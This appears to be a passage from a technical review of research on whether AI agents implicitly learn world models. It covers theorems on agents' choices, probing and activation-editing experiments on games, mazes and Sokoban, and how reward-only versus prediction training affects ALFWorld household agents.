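Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely. If one grip works better than another, the agent will choose it whether the chances are 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. The formal proof uses a more extreme case, in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

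This matters for language-model agents because a task can take many steps without requiring the agent to compare distant outcomes. In the apple task, an agent could succeed with just a rule for what to do next in each situation. A long trajectory is therefore not enough to show that an agent has the competence the theorem requires.

### The paper's experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their algorithm in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table shows the mean error for three amounts of training.

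| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Longer goals help at first, then make almost no difference, probably because the algorithm can't recover more than the agent has learned. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps provide about 100 observations of each. Every combination had at most five possible outcomes, so a typical probability was around 0.2. Estimating that from 100 observations usually leaves an error of about 0.03.

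Each agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the main assumption of the theorem. The theorem's guarantee therefore did not apply to these agents, but the algorithm still worked well on average, which is encouraging for its practical use.

The experiment is weak evidence that skill produces world models, though. According to an appendix, the agents were model-based, meaning they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used those estimates to plan. The algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the experiment was a fair test of whether it could recover an existing model, and it did. The experiment didn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

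### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents rarely meet the paper's conditions. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and an agent in ALFWorld can't see inside a closed microwave. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to both situations.

Randomness in the agent's choices weakens the result. A robot that flips a coin to choose between the two buttons picks the better alternative half the time, so it does at least half as well as the best robot, but its choices give no information about the gripper. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Randomness also increases the maximum error. For the gripper, with a hundred tries and a failure rate of 0.1, it rises from 0.048 to about 0.074.

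The result also extends to hidden states, even when every state looks the same to the agent and it seems to have no way of learning anything. Cifuentes explains that the test goals have no time limit, so after pressing a button the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. Only its first decision requires knowledge. But the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent must know the true probabilities to choose well, and it might achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the true probabilities. A time penalty could also make the result false. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect that an agent in a partly hidden kitchen will learn about the hidden part.

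Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. "At most seven successes in ten tries" covers 968 different sequences of success and failure. The simpler version offers only two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. If the probability of success is p, the best agent prefers the successes when

p^r > (1 − p)^s

and changing r and s gradually narrows down p.

The experiments with model-based agents suggested that good average performance might be enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a theorem based on average performance, which also covers agents that choose at random. However, its error bound includes a term that is at least as large as the average failure rate and does not shrink as goals get longer. An agent that does well almost everywhere could have a low average failure rate yet know nothing about the one part of its environment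 where it fails.

Richens and colleagues observe that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate world model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some agents can't meet this condition. If a deterministic agent bases its choices only on the goal and the current state, and is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some longer goal on which it does worse. Small errors compound, so an agent that is 99% as reliable as the best one on a single step is only about 37% as reliable over a hundred such steps. An experimenter therefore can't get precise probabilities from a mediocre agent simply by asking about longer goals.

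### From the theorem to language models

The theorem seems especially powerful for ALFWorld. In a given state of the kitchen, heating the apple either works or doesn't, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, and the error bound is zero for any failure rate below 100%. An agent that satisfied the theorem's premise would have to know exactly which actions work.

But the premise includes goals that nobody sets in ALFWorld. For example, the agent might be told either to go to the fridge and then heat the apple successfully, or to go to the sink and then try to heat the apple and fail, and it would have to choose sensibly between the two. An agent could complete all six types of ALFWorld task perfectly without being able to handle this request. Fine-tuning might even make an agent worse at unusual requests, if it learned to treat every instruction as one of the six types.

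*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that even an agent that performs well on only a limited set of intended outcomes has a partial world model, covering the actions relevant to them. Lu, Wu and their co-authors get a similar result for individual transitions. In a maze with 625 states, they tested which transitions an agent handled accurately enough to pass. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door at places that had passed, but it often got stuck in loops at places that had failed, where the task was to write on a paper with a pen. The test requires a reliable estimate of the true probabilities, so it is more useful for checking an agent in a simulator than for learning about an unfamiliar environment.

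An agent's partial knowledge may cover only what affects its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out which of several environments they are in. Suppose two kitchens look identical, but the microwave works in only one of them. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that tells them apart. This doesn't show that its memory contains the other rules of either kitchen. Yamin and colleagues prove this only under further assumptions, including that the memory is sufficient to estimate the value of goals designed to test one-step predictions.

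A policy can also contain information about the environment without being a simulator. If a printed list of which button to press for each goal replaced the gripper robot's decision-making, the list would simulate nothing and couldn't answer questions about grippers. But it would still switch from red to green at seven, so an experimenter could use it to calculate the same estimate of 0.65. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

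A language model could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still do badly at predicting the next observation or writing PDDL rules, because it might be unable to put into words the information its choices contain. Conversely, an algorithm that uses only choices would underestimate a model that had an accurate picture of the kitchen but acted badly.

The theorem also does not imply that every improvement in skill should improve prediction. The failure rate δ has to cover the goal in the relevant set that the agent is worst at, so getting better at heating apples might not change it. Even if δ falls, only the maximum possible error falls with it. The actual error may already have been well below that maximum, and could rise without exceeding the new one. The theorem is therefore consistent with experiments in which reward-only training makes household agents more successful but worse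 at prediction.

The theorem also does not specify when an agent must learn about its environment. If a language model became a general agent, its choices would have to contain the relevant information, but the model could have learned that information in pre-training and only learned to use it in agent training. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to joint gains, which are changes between two points in training.

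The proof could still inspire a useful experiment. Researchers could offer a language-model agent pairs of goals like the ones above, before and after agent training, and record which it pursues. If its choices after training implied more accurate transition probabilities, that would be evidence of better knowledge, independent of the model's skill at writing descriptions. Researchers would first need to check that the model understood the goals. One alternative has 968 acceptable sequences, so a wrong choice might reflect poor arithmetic more than an inaccurate picture of the kitchen. The simpler goals that Cifuentes describes would therefore be better to start with.

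### Acting without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view to Craik's. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model, and that constant interaction with it can produce intelligent behaviour without explicit internal representations.

There are good practical reasons for an agent to do without a world model. A robot that can look again doesn't need to predict what it will see. Its sensors show where a chair is now, even if its internal map is out of date. Similarly, an agent in ALFWorld can open the microwave, find an egg it hadn't predicted, and then choose its next command. Accurate models of real environments are also hard to learn, and small errors can ruin a long plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that model-free agents now generalise across many tasks and environments, and that this has largely supported Brooks's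 view.

They reply that an agent can be model-free in its design and still have a world model in its policy. If it can handle a wide range of long goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities, whether or not anyone intended it to learn them. They conclude that there is no model-free shortcut to general agents, because becoming one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the environment. They also take this as a reason to build agents with explicit models, but that inference is weaker, since an equally capable model-free agent would have learned the same information. The proof doesn't show which kind of agent is easier to train.

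Brooks could accept most of this, because the theorem doesn't require an internal map that the agent consults, and for immediate goals it doesn't require a world model at all. The disagreement is about how often an agent must commit to an action before it can see the result. The gripper robot has to press a button before its first attempt, and it can't work out which one by looking at the glass. In most household tasks, an agent can try something, read the reply and try something else. Feedback can then replace much of the prediction the agent would otherwise need, especially when mistakes waste only time.

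Researchers can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether it contains anything closer to what Craik had in mind. They have to look inside it, as researchers did when they found plans in the activations of a model-free agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

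## What training on actions leaves inside a model

An agent's choices can reveal only some of the information in its activations. To look for the rest, Emami and colleagues probed the Gemma 2 models they had fine-tuned on puzzle plans. Each plan gave a goal, a starting state and a list of actions, with no description of the states in between. The trained models solved nearly all new problems of a familiar size, but the probabilities they gave to valid actions depended heavily on the kind of plan they had trained on.

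### Three kinds of training plan

One of the puzzles, Blocksworld, has a table, some labelled blocks and an arm that moves them one at a time. The arm can't take a block that has another on top. Suppose block C is on block A, block B stands next to them, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan is

(unstack C A), (put-down C), (pick-up A), (stack A B)

Emami and colleagues produced their training plans in three ways:

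- A random walk chooses among the valid actions with equal probability and stops after at most five steps. Wherever it stops becomes the goal. In the example, it would begin with (unstack C A) half the time and with (pick-up B) the other half.
- A cycle-free walk works in the same way but can't return to a state it has already visited. Once it has taken C off A, it can't put C straight back.
- A near-optimal plan comes from a standard planning program, which searches for a short route from a given start to a given goal.

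The researchers cut the three Blocksworld collections to the same size, about 22,000 plans, and trained three copies of the model on each. The training loss covered the whole text, including the descriptions of the start and goal, so the models were trained to write state descriptions, but never to write what a particular action had changed. They could learn about effects only indirectly, by learning to predict the right actions.

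### Equal success and unequal probabilities

These are the average results for Blocksworld. The familiar problems had three to five blocks, as in training.

| Training plans | Familiar problems solved | Plans passing the ranking test | Six-block goals reached | Six-block plans with no invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Cycle-free walks | 99% | 36% | 53% | 53% |
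| Near-optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 64% |

The pattern was similar in Logistics, the puzzle about flying packages between cities. The models solved 99–100% of familiar problems, but passed the ranking test on 82% of plans after training on random walks, 33% after training on cycle-free walks and 4% after training on near-optimal plans.

The ranking test requires every valid next action to outrank every invalid one. With three blocks there are 18 possible commands, and only two are valid at the start of the example. One of these, (pick-up B), doesn't help reach the goal, so training on near-optimal plans would do little to make a model rank it above the 16 invalid commands. The model might even rank (pick-up A) higher, because it belongs in the plan two steps later, although it is impossible while C is on top of A.

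Cycle-free walks cause a similar problem. In both puzzles, the next action can always undo the last one, but a cycle-free walk never does this. So after the first step, there is always at least one valid action that never appeared in that position during training. A model that imitated its training data perfectly would give this action zero probability and could pass the test only by luck. Emami and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for the low scores after cycle-free walks.

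They also conclude that broader coverage of the state space gives a more accurate world model. In the ranking test, however, the two kinds of walk differed in the range of actions the model saw from each state, not in the number of states covered. Three, four and five blocks have 22, 125 and 866 possible arrangements, counting those with a block in the arm, for a total of 1,013. Before the researchers trimmed them, both collections of walks contained exactly 1,013 different goals, so both had reached every state of the puzzle.

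### What the probes could read

The validity probes barely distinguished between the models. From the middle layers upwards, they worked almost perfectly after all three kinds of training.

Other probes tested individual facts about the state after an action. A problem with five blocks has up to 36 such facts. The probes identified perfectly whether the arm was empty, but did badly on whether one particular block was on another. In Logistics, the location of a package was the hardest fact to identify. Part of the difference may come from how often each fact is true. The arm is empty about half the time, but a particular block is rarely on another particular block, so the probe has few positive examples to learn from.

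The probes could read whether (unstack C A) was valid but had trouble reading which block was on which. This is still odd, since the action is valid only if C is on A. A possible reason is that the probes read the activations at the words of the action itself. To process those words, the model needs information about whether C is on A, but not about how the other blocks are stacked. It could check each action as it comes without keeping a complete description of the table in one place.

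Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, found evidence of this kind of selectiveness. They gave language models a task of moving objects between containers, then probed for descriptions of the state at several levels of detail. The most detailed level kept everything needed to predict future states. The coarsest kept only enough to choose the best action, such as which object to handle next and where it was. Formally, a description φ of this coarse kind can treat two states as the same only if the best action π* is the same in both:

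φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if π*(s₁) = π*(s₂)

Fine-tuning strengthened the models' tendency to keep goal-oriented descriptions of the environment rather than its full state and dynamics. An agent could therefore improve at its task while its activations became less informative about the environment in general.

Emami and colleagues also trained versions of their models on plans that spelled out the state after every action. This did not significantly change the results of the validity probes, and it had mixed effects on the ranking test. In Blocksworld, the pass rate fell from 36% to 20% for models trained on cycle-free walks but rose from 9% to 19% for those trained on near-optimal plans. In Logistics, adding the states left the models trained on the two kinds of walk reaching only 5% and 2% of goals. The extra text seems to have made the task harder to learn, because these models' success returned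 to 97% on average when they were trained on more plans.

### Six blocks

The last two columns of the table come from problems larger than any in training. The random-walk models had done best on the ranking test, yet they reached no goals with six blocks. Most of their plans still obeyed the rules, and they produced a larger share of valid plans than the other models did.

This result could mean that knowing which actions are possible is of little use for planning, or it could reflect the short training plans. Moving a block takes two actions, so a random walk of five actions can move two blocks and pick up a third. Many six-block problems need more than that, and a model that had learned to stop within five actions would fail on them however well it understood the puzzle. Short plans also offer fewer chances to break a rule, which could explain the high share of valid plans. Training on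 longer random walks would help separate these explanations.

The difference between 53% and 59% means little, because results after near-optimal training had a standard deviation of 27 points across the three copies. With ten blocks, the cycle-free models reached none of the goals and the near-optimal ones reached 6%.

The validity probes still worked well on the larger problems for all the models, but the random-walk models' output probabilities no longer separated valid actions from invalid ones. A model could therefore have good information in its activations and still plan badly or assign poor probabilities to actions. Models that planned equally well on familiar problems could also have very different probabilities. To an experimenter who measured only task success and the ranking test, near-optimal training would have seemed to produce skill with almost no world model, whereas replacing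 the ranking test with the probes would have made it seem to produce both skill and a world model.

### Detours in Manhattan

A larger experiment gives better evidence that varied actions matter. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. Some models trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. Nearly every turn the models rated most likely was legal, whichever data they had trained on.

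The researchers then replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours. With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, the model trained on shortest routes completed 8% of its routes without an illegal turn, while the random-walk model completed all of its routes without one.

The random-walk model also had about 17 times as many parameters and 39 times as much training text, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the variety of routes was responsible. But Vafa and colleagues trained another large model on shortest routes through slightly altered versions of the map, with 14 times as much text as the first model, and it completed just 3% of its routes when it met detours. More data and a larger model evidently didn't help much when all the training routes were efficient. The results were similar for the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games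 failed at once when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while a model trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly.

Developers often train agents only on successful trajectories, as Zeng and colleagues did for AgentInstruct. Such data resembles the shortest routes more than the random walks. It may teach an agent to complete household tasks but little about what unhelpful actions would do, so a test that includes those actions could fail to measure much of what the agent has learned.

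### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Emami and colleagues write that fine-tuning enables the models to encode whether actions are valid, but they probed only the fine-tuned models. The original Gemma 2 might have encoded validity just as well, since it had already learned from a great deal of code and mathematics, and Blocksworld is a standard example in AI textbooks.

The paper cites earlier research in which pre-trained models were poor at predicting which actions were valid. But that research looked only at the models' outputs, and the near-optimal Gemma models show that outputs can be poor even when the activations contain the information, so the earlier research can't replace probing the original model.

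For the Manhattan models, Vafa and colleagues used a transformer with random weights as a baseline. A probe identified the current intersection from its activations 10% of the time, compared with 91–99% for the trained models. That baseline suits a model trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned model has to be compared with the same model before fine-tuning.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) using only rewards. They used GRPO and rewarded good moves, legal moves and correct formatting. The trained models chose a best move in 27–76% of positions. The original models did so in only 0.4–8%, even when the researchers forced them to use the required format, so better formatting can't explain most of the gain.

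The researchers then probed the strongest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, before and after training. They scored the probes by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probes scored 1.000 both times on whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the board was legal. On other properties, including the strategic situation (for example, that a player must block), they scored between 0.68 and 0.86, and none of these scores changed by more than 0.005.

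The model became much better at the game, but what probes could read about the game barely changed, even though the scores that weren't already perfect had room to rise. Training did rearrange the activations, making the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers. Nagar and Tan conclude that training changed which features dominated without adding or removing information.

That conclusion covers only the properties the researchers tested, at the last word of the prompt. The model might work out the strategic situation later, while it writes its reasoning. Each training example also asked for a single move in a game that any language model has encountered in its training data, so the result may not extend to agents in unfamiliar environments. Still, the result shows that a probe can mislead without a baseline. If the researchers had probed only the trained model, they would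 have found near-perfect information about the board and might have credited the training with it.

Some information inside the model also seemed to have no influence on its moves. Probes could perfectly separate normal boards from boards that can't occur in a real game, but the model still played as usual on the impossible boards.

### Why editing is stronger evidence than decoding

Since a probe can find information that the model never uses, researchers also edit the activations and watch what the model does.

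Suppose a probe on a household agent reads that the microwave is closed. An experimenter could alter the activations so that the probe reads "open", while leaving the text in front of the agent unchanged. If the agent then skipped the command to open the microwave, its choice must have depended on the activations that had changed. A good experiment also tries random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance could affect behaviour. (Researchers can edit a model's weights as well, but the edits here are all to activations.)

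A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the model might not use the information, or it might have another copy of it, such as in a different layer or in the prompt.

Most experiments of this type use games and puzzles, such as Othello and the Rubik's Cube (*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, 2025), because a program can list their exact state. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a model to produce legal Othello moves, found the board position in its activations, and edited that position to control its moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that vector addition was enough to make these edits, provided the probes labeled pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

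The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses these two kinds of evidence to define weak and strong senses of "world model". A weak world model is one that researchers can read from the activations. A strong one must also be coherent, affect what the model does and help it generalise to new situations. According to the survey, the evidence mostly supports the weak kind.

Edits can also show that a model has a better map than its behaviour suggests. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes of their random-walk model and found that it contained impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) came to a different conclusion about the same model in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether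 its next turn led to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

The model made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and the signal for its current position weakens after many moves when the destination is still far away. The pattern for a different intersection can then dominate. Strengthening the correct signal substantially reduced the probability of illegal turns.

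They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. With that signal removed, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. The random-walk Gemma models failed in a similar way with six blocks, where they made mostly valid plans that reached no goals. Nobody has tried removing a signal like this from the Gemma models, so it is unknown whether the cause was similar.

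### Editing plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of editing a trained agent. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent neural network, not a language model. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves and had no separate module for predicting what its moves would do.

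For each square, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also answer "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations that a layer assigned to that square, yet it did far better than a similar probe that used the board itself. The agent must therefore have computed information that the probe couldn't extract from the board alone.

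Together, the answers for all the squares form a plan of connected paths that lead boxes to targets. The plans became more accurate when the researchers gave the agent extra time to compute by making it stand still for five steps before its first move.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent followed these plans by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

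| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their success varied, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. Perhaps a strong disturbance on the short route is sometimes enough to turn the agent away from it. But the probe vectors worked much better on average in every layer.

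The same activations predict where the boxes will go and influence where the agent pushes them, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism, at least in this agent. The researchers also found that, early in training, the plans became readable at about the time the agent started to benefit from extra thinking time. This makes it more likely that reward-only training produced the plans.

However, the probes detect a plan rather than a set of rules. A prediction that a box will move left depends on the agent's intention to push it left, as well as on how boxes behave. The edits don't show whether the agent could predict the result of a push it didn't intend to make, which is the ability that tests of explicit world-model accuracy measure in language models. The network's layout, unlike a language model's, also matches the board square by square, so the researchers knew where to look and what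 to change.

### A language model's map before and after reasoning

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both decoding and editing experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model moved through mazes drawn in text characters and saw the whole maze at every turn. The researchers did no agent training, so their results concern what a capable model encodes, not how training changes those encodings.

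Arghal and colleagues probed the model's activations before and after it reasoned. The probe was used to predict whether each cell of the maze contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Its accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards, while accuracy in predicting the next move from the activations rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. They suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the maze to choosing a move.

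The decoded maps were blurred. The probe often marked several cells near the agent as containing the agent, and it was poor at finding walls. Some of its accuracy may have come from the cell coordinates it received along with the activations. In an 11-by-11 maze, for example, a third of the cells form the outer wall, which is in the same place in every maze of that size.

A linear probe managed only 39% where a small neural network reached 76%, which the researchers take as a sign that the map is encoded non-linearly. But the design of the linear probe made it bound to fail. It calculated each cell's score by adding a term for the activations to a term for the coordinates:

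score = w · activations + a·x + b·y + c

In a given maze, the activation term is the same for every cell, so the probe could not use the activations to identify which cell the agent was in, however the model had encoded the agent's position.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Among moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map, so an inaccurate internal picture of the maze may explain some of the errors. But the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one, which suggests that the model had more accurate information than the probe could recover.

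To edit the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this one layer at a time changed none of 456 moves. Replacing the activations in every layer at once always changed the move when done at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Neither success is strong evidence about the map, because replacing every layer at the text of the maze is almost the same as showing the model another maze, and a replacement just before the answer may simply transfer the chosen move. The same doubt applies to an edit by Nagar and Tan, who copied activations between pairs of noughts-and-crosses boards. Copying at layer 25 of 28 changed the move to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, but copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

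In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers altered what language models encoded about an opponent's strategy in repeated games. In about 70% of trials, this brought the models' play closer to how they played against an opponent who really used the newly encoded strategy. The researchers conclude that the encoded beliefs affect the models' actions, but only weakly.

A follow-up on GPT-OSS-20B helps to explain why its maps were so hard to edit. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used a maze with a key and a locked door. Probes could read the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The researchers then asked how well each move suited the positions that the probe considered likely. They defined the gap between belief and action as

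gap = max over a′ of E[V(state after a′)] − E[V(state after the chosen action)]

where E is the average over possible states, weighted by the probe's probabilities, and V is the value the model seems to place on a state, judging by its choices. If the model picks the action that looks best given those probabilities, the gap is zero. On average it fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so the moves fitted the decoded states better even though the decoded positions had become less accurate. The figure for before reasoning is shaky, however. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of unseen choices among four directions, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

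Okcu and colleagues also compared edits to the activations with edits to the written reasoning. Adding a vector associated with a particular move over the last 12 words or word parts of the reasoning produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all of one layer's activations over that stretch with those from another decision produced the other decision's move at most 20.8% of the time. Editing the text had a much larger effect. When the researchers kept the maze but gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60–67% to the move from that decision and only 13–17% to its original move. This happened even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning, so the model was unlikely to be just copying a stated answer. Much of what a reasoning agent uses to choose its next move may therefore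 be in the text it has written, and a probe that reads only a few activations at the end could easily miss it.

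## Household agents: reward training that makes prediction worse

*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one language model acted and predicted in ALFWorld, both before and after agent training, which the experiments described so far did not do. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on task success alone raised the share of household tasks it completed from 18% to 78%, but by the paper's measure it became worse at predicting the game's next observation than it had been before this training. A copy that was trained on prediction first went on to complete 84% of tasks and kept most of what it had gained in prediction.

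### Rewarding predictions that come close

The prediction training follows a method from Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*. The model reads the recent history and a possible action, writes some reasoning, and then describes what it expects to observe next. A separate embedding model turns both this description and the game's real observation into long lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. In ALFWorld the reward is

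r = 1 if cos(E(predicted), E(actual)) > 0.8, and 0 otherwise

where E(·) is the embedding of a text and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The model makes eight predictions for the same action, and GRPO reinforces the ones that pass.

To collect training data, Yu and colleagues had the untrained model attempt 2,048 household tasks three times each. These attempts gave them about 21,000 examples of a situation, an action and its result. They trained a second model to filter out the easy examples, and dropped most of those whose results it predicted closely at least once in ten attempts. This left 15,813 examples, collected without an expert or any information about whether the task had succeeded.

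In one sample prediction, the task is to put a knife on a side table, and the proposed action is to go to a countertop. The trained model predicts that the countertop will have a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop has forks, a spoon and bottles, but also sponges, a mug and a spatula. Instead of a knife, it has two butterknives, which ALFWorld treats as a different kind of object. No model could have determined all this before the agent reached the countertop. Much of what the method rewards is therefore sensible guessing about where people keep things, though it also rewards knowledge of what actions do.

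The predictions did improve. On 512 new examples, the share that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. A model can learn to earn a reward without getting better at the task, so Yu and colleagues also had people judge 100 predictions from each model without knowing which model had made them. A prediction counted as correct only if it captured everything important for the task. By this stricter standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67%.

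The table shows how the same training affected task success. τ²-Bench is a customer-service test in which the agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools. For that test, the researchers started from a different model, Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ALFWorld success | τ²-Bench success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Prediction training | 32.6% | 38.8% |
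| Reward-only training | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Prediction training therefore improved both prediction and task completion, although it never rewarded finishing a task. The second row shows a control that Text2World lacked, in which the model trained on the same examples for the same time but was rewarded only for producing well-formed output. This barely helped, so better formatting and exposure to kitchen text can't explain most of the gain.

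The control does not show whether the predictions had to be correct. When Che and colleagues audited this kind of training, they still found substantial gains in task success after replacing the true outcomes with mismatched ones. Part of the improvement may also come from steadier behaviour. In ALFWorld, the share of actions that were invalid or did little, such as looking around again, fell from 59% to 39%.

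The method's results also depended on how the researchers scored predictions. When a large language model scored them instead of the embedding model, ALFWorld success after training was 14.5% with yes-or-no scoring and 3.6% with partial credit, compared with 13.0% for the untrained model. The large language model sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment.

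### Six versions of one household agent

Xu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, trained their own models with the same recipe. They measured success separately on tasks like those in training and on tasks outside the training distribution. The last two rows use ordinary supervised fine-tuning for the prediction stage, so the model has to reproduce each observation word for word.

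| Training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 15.6% | 17.7% |
| Prediction training | 33.6% | 31.8% | 32.7% |
| Reward-only training | 84.6% | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| Prediction, then reward | 87.0% | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Supervised prediction | 5.0% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Supervised prediction, then reward | 66.4% | 55.2% | 60.8% |

Reward-only training achieved 61 of the 67 points that separate the untrained model from the best one. Practising prediction first added 2.4 points on familiar tasks and 9.9 on unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, with gains of 4.6 and 10.9 points. This pattern fits the idea that the agent uses what it learned from practising prediction, since being able to guess where a knife might be should help most in an unfamiliar place. But an agent that searches more widely would have the same advantage.

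Supervised prediction training made the agent fail almost every task. Yu and colleagues had found the same, with success falling to 2.8%. They blame training the model to reproduce exact wording, which makes it learn details such as the number the game gives to each fork. The model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 77.3 to 67.2, whereas their own method lowered it only to 74.9. A model that has lost this much general ability may fail at household tasks whatever it has learned about the environment, so this failure isn't good evidence that predictive knowledge is useless for acting.

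The two papers disagree about whether such a model can recover. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, reward training brought it back to 80.4%, about level with reward-only training, but Xu and colleagues got only 60.8%. The papers average familiar and unfamiliar tasks differently, which accounts for about one point of the gap, and they do not explain the rest. A gap of about twenty points between two attempts at the same recipe is also a reason to be cautious about smaller differences, such as six points between two models. The error margins in the weight experiments come from running each trained model three times, not from repeating the training.

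The benefit of practising prediction first also depended on the settings. Xu and colleagues varied the prediction stage in five ways, then gave each model the same reward training.

| Prediction stage | After prediction training | After reward training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 32.7% | 84.4% |
| Looser similarity threshold (0.5) | 10.2% | 71.9% |
| Stricter similarity threshold (0.9) | 18.2% | 76.1% |
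| Examples from expert play | 16.4% | 74.0% |
| Three steps predicted at once | 21.5% | 75.6% |
| Language model as judge | 17.2% | 78.7% |

Four of the five variations scored below the 78.3% reached by reward-only training, and one scored about the same. Only the original recipe clearly helped. Its success can't be explained by longer training alone. The prediction stage added about 8 hours to 30 hours of reward training, but the variations also had a prediction stage and didn't benefit. It would be useful to know how accurately each model predicted, because the case for transfer would be stronger if the best predictor also became the best agent.

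### How reward-only training affected prediction

Xu and colleagues tested prediction on 512 transitions that they had kept out of the prediction training. They gave each model the history, the action and the real next observation, and measured how uncertain it was about each token of that observation. Prediction training reduced this uncertainty, while training on reward alone raised it above the untrained model's level. A model trained first on prediction and then on reward kept most of the improvement from prediction training. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in a chart.

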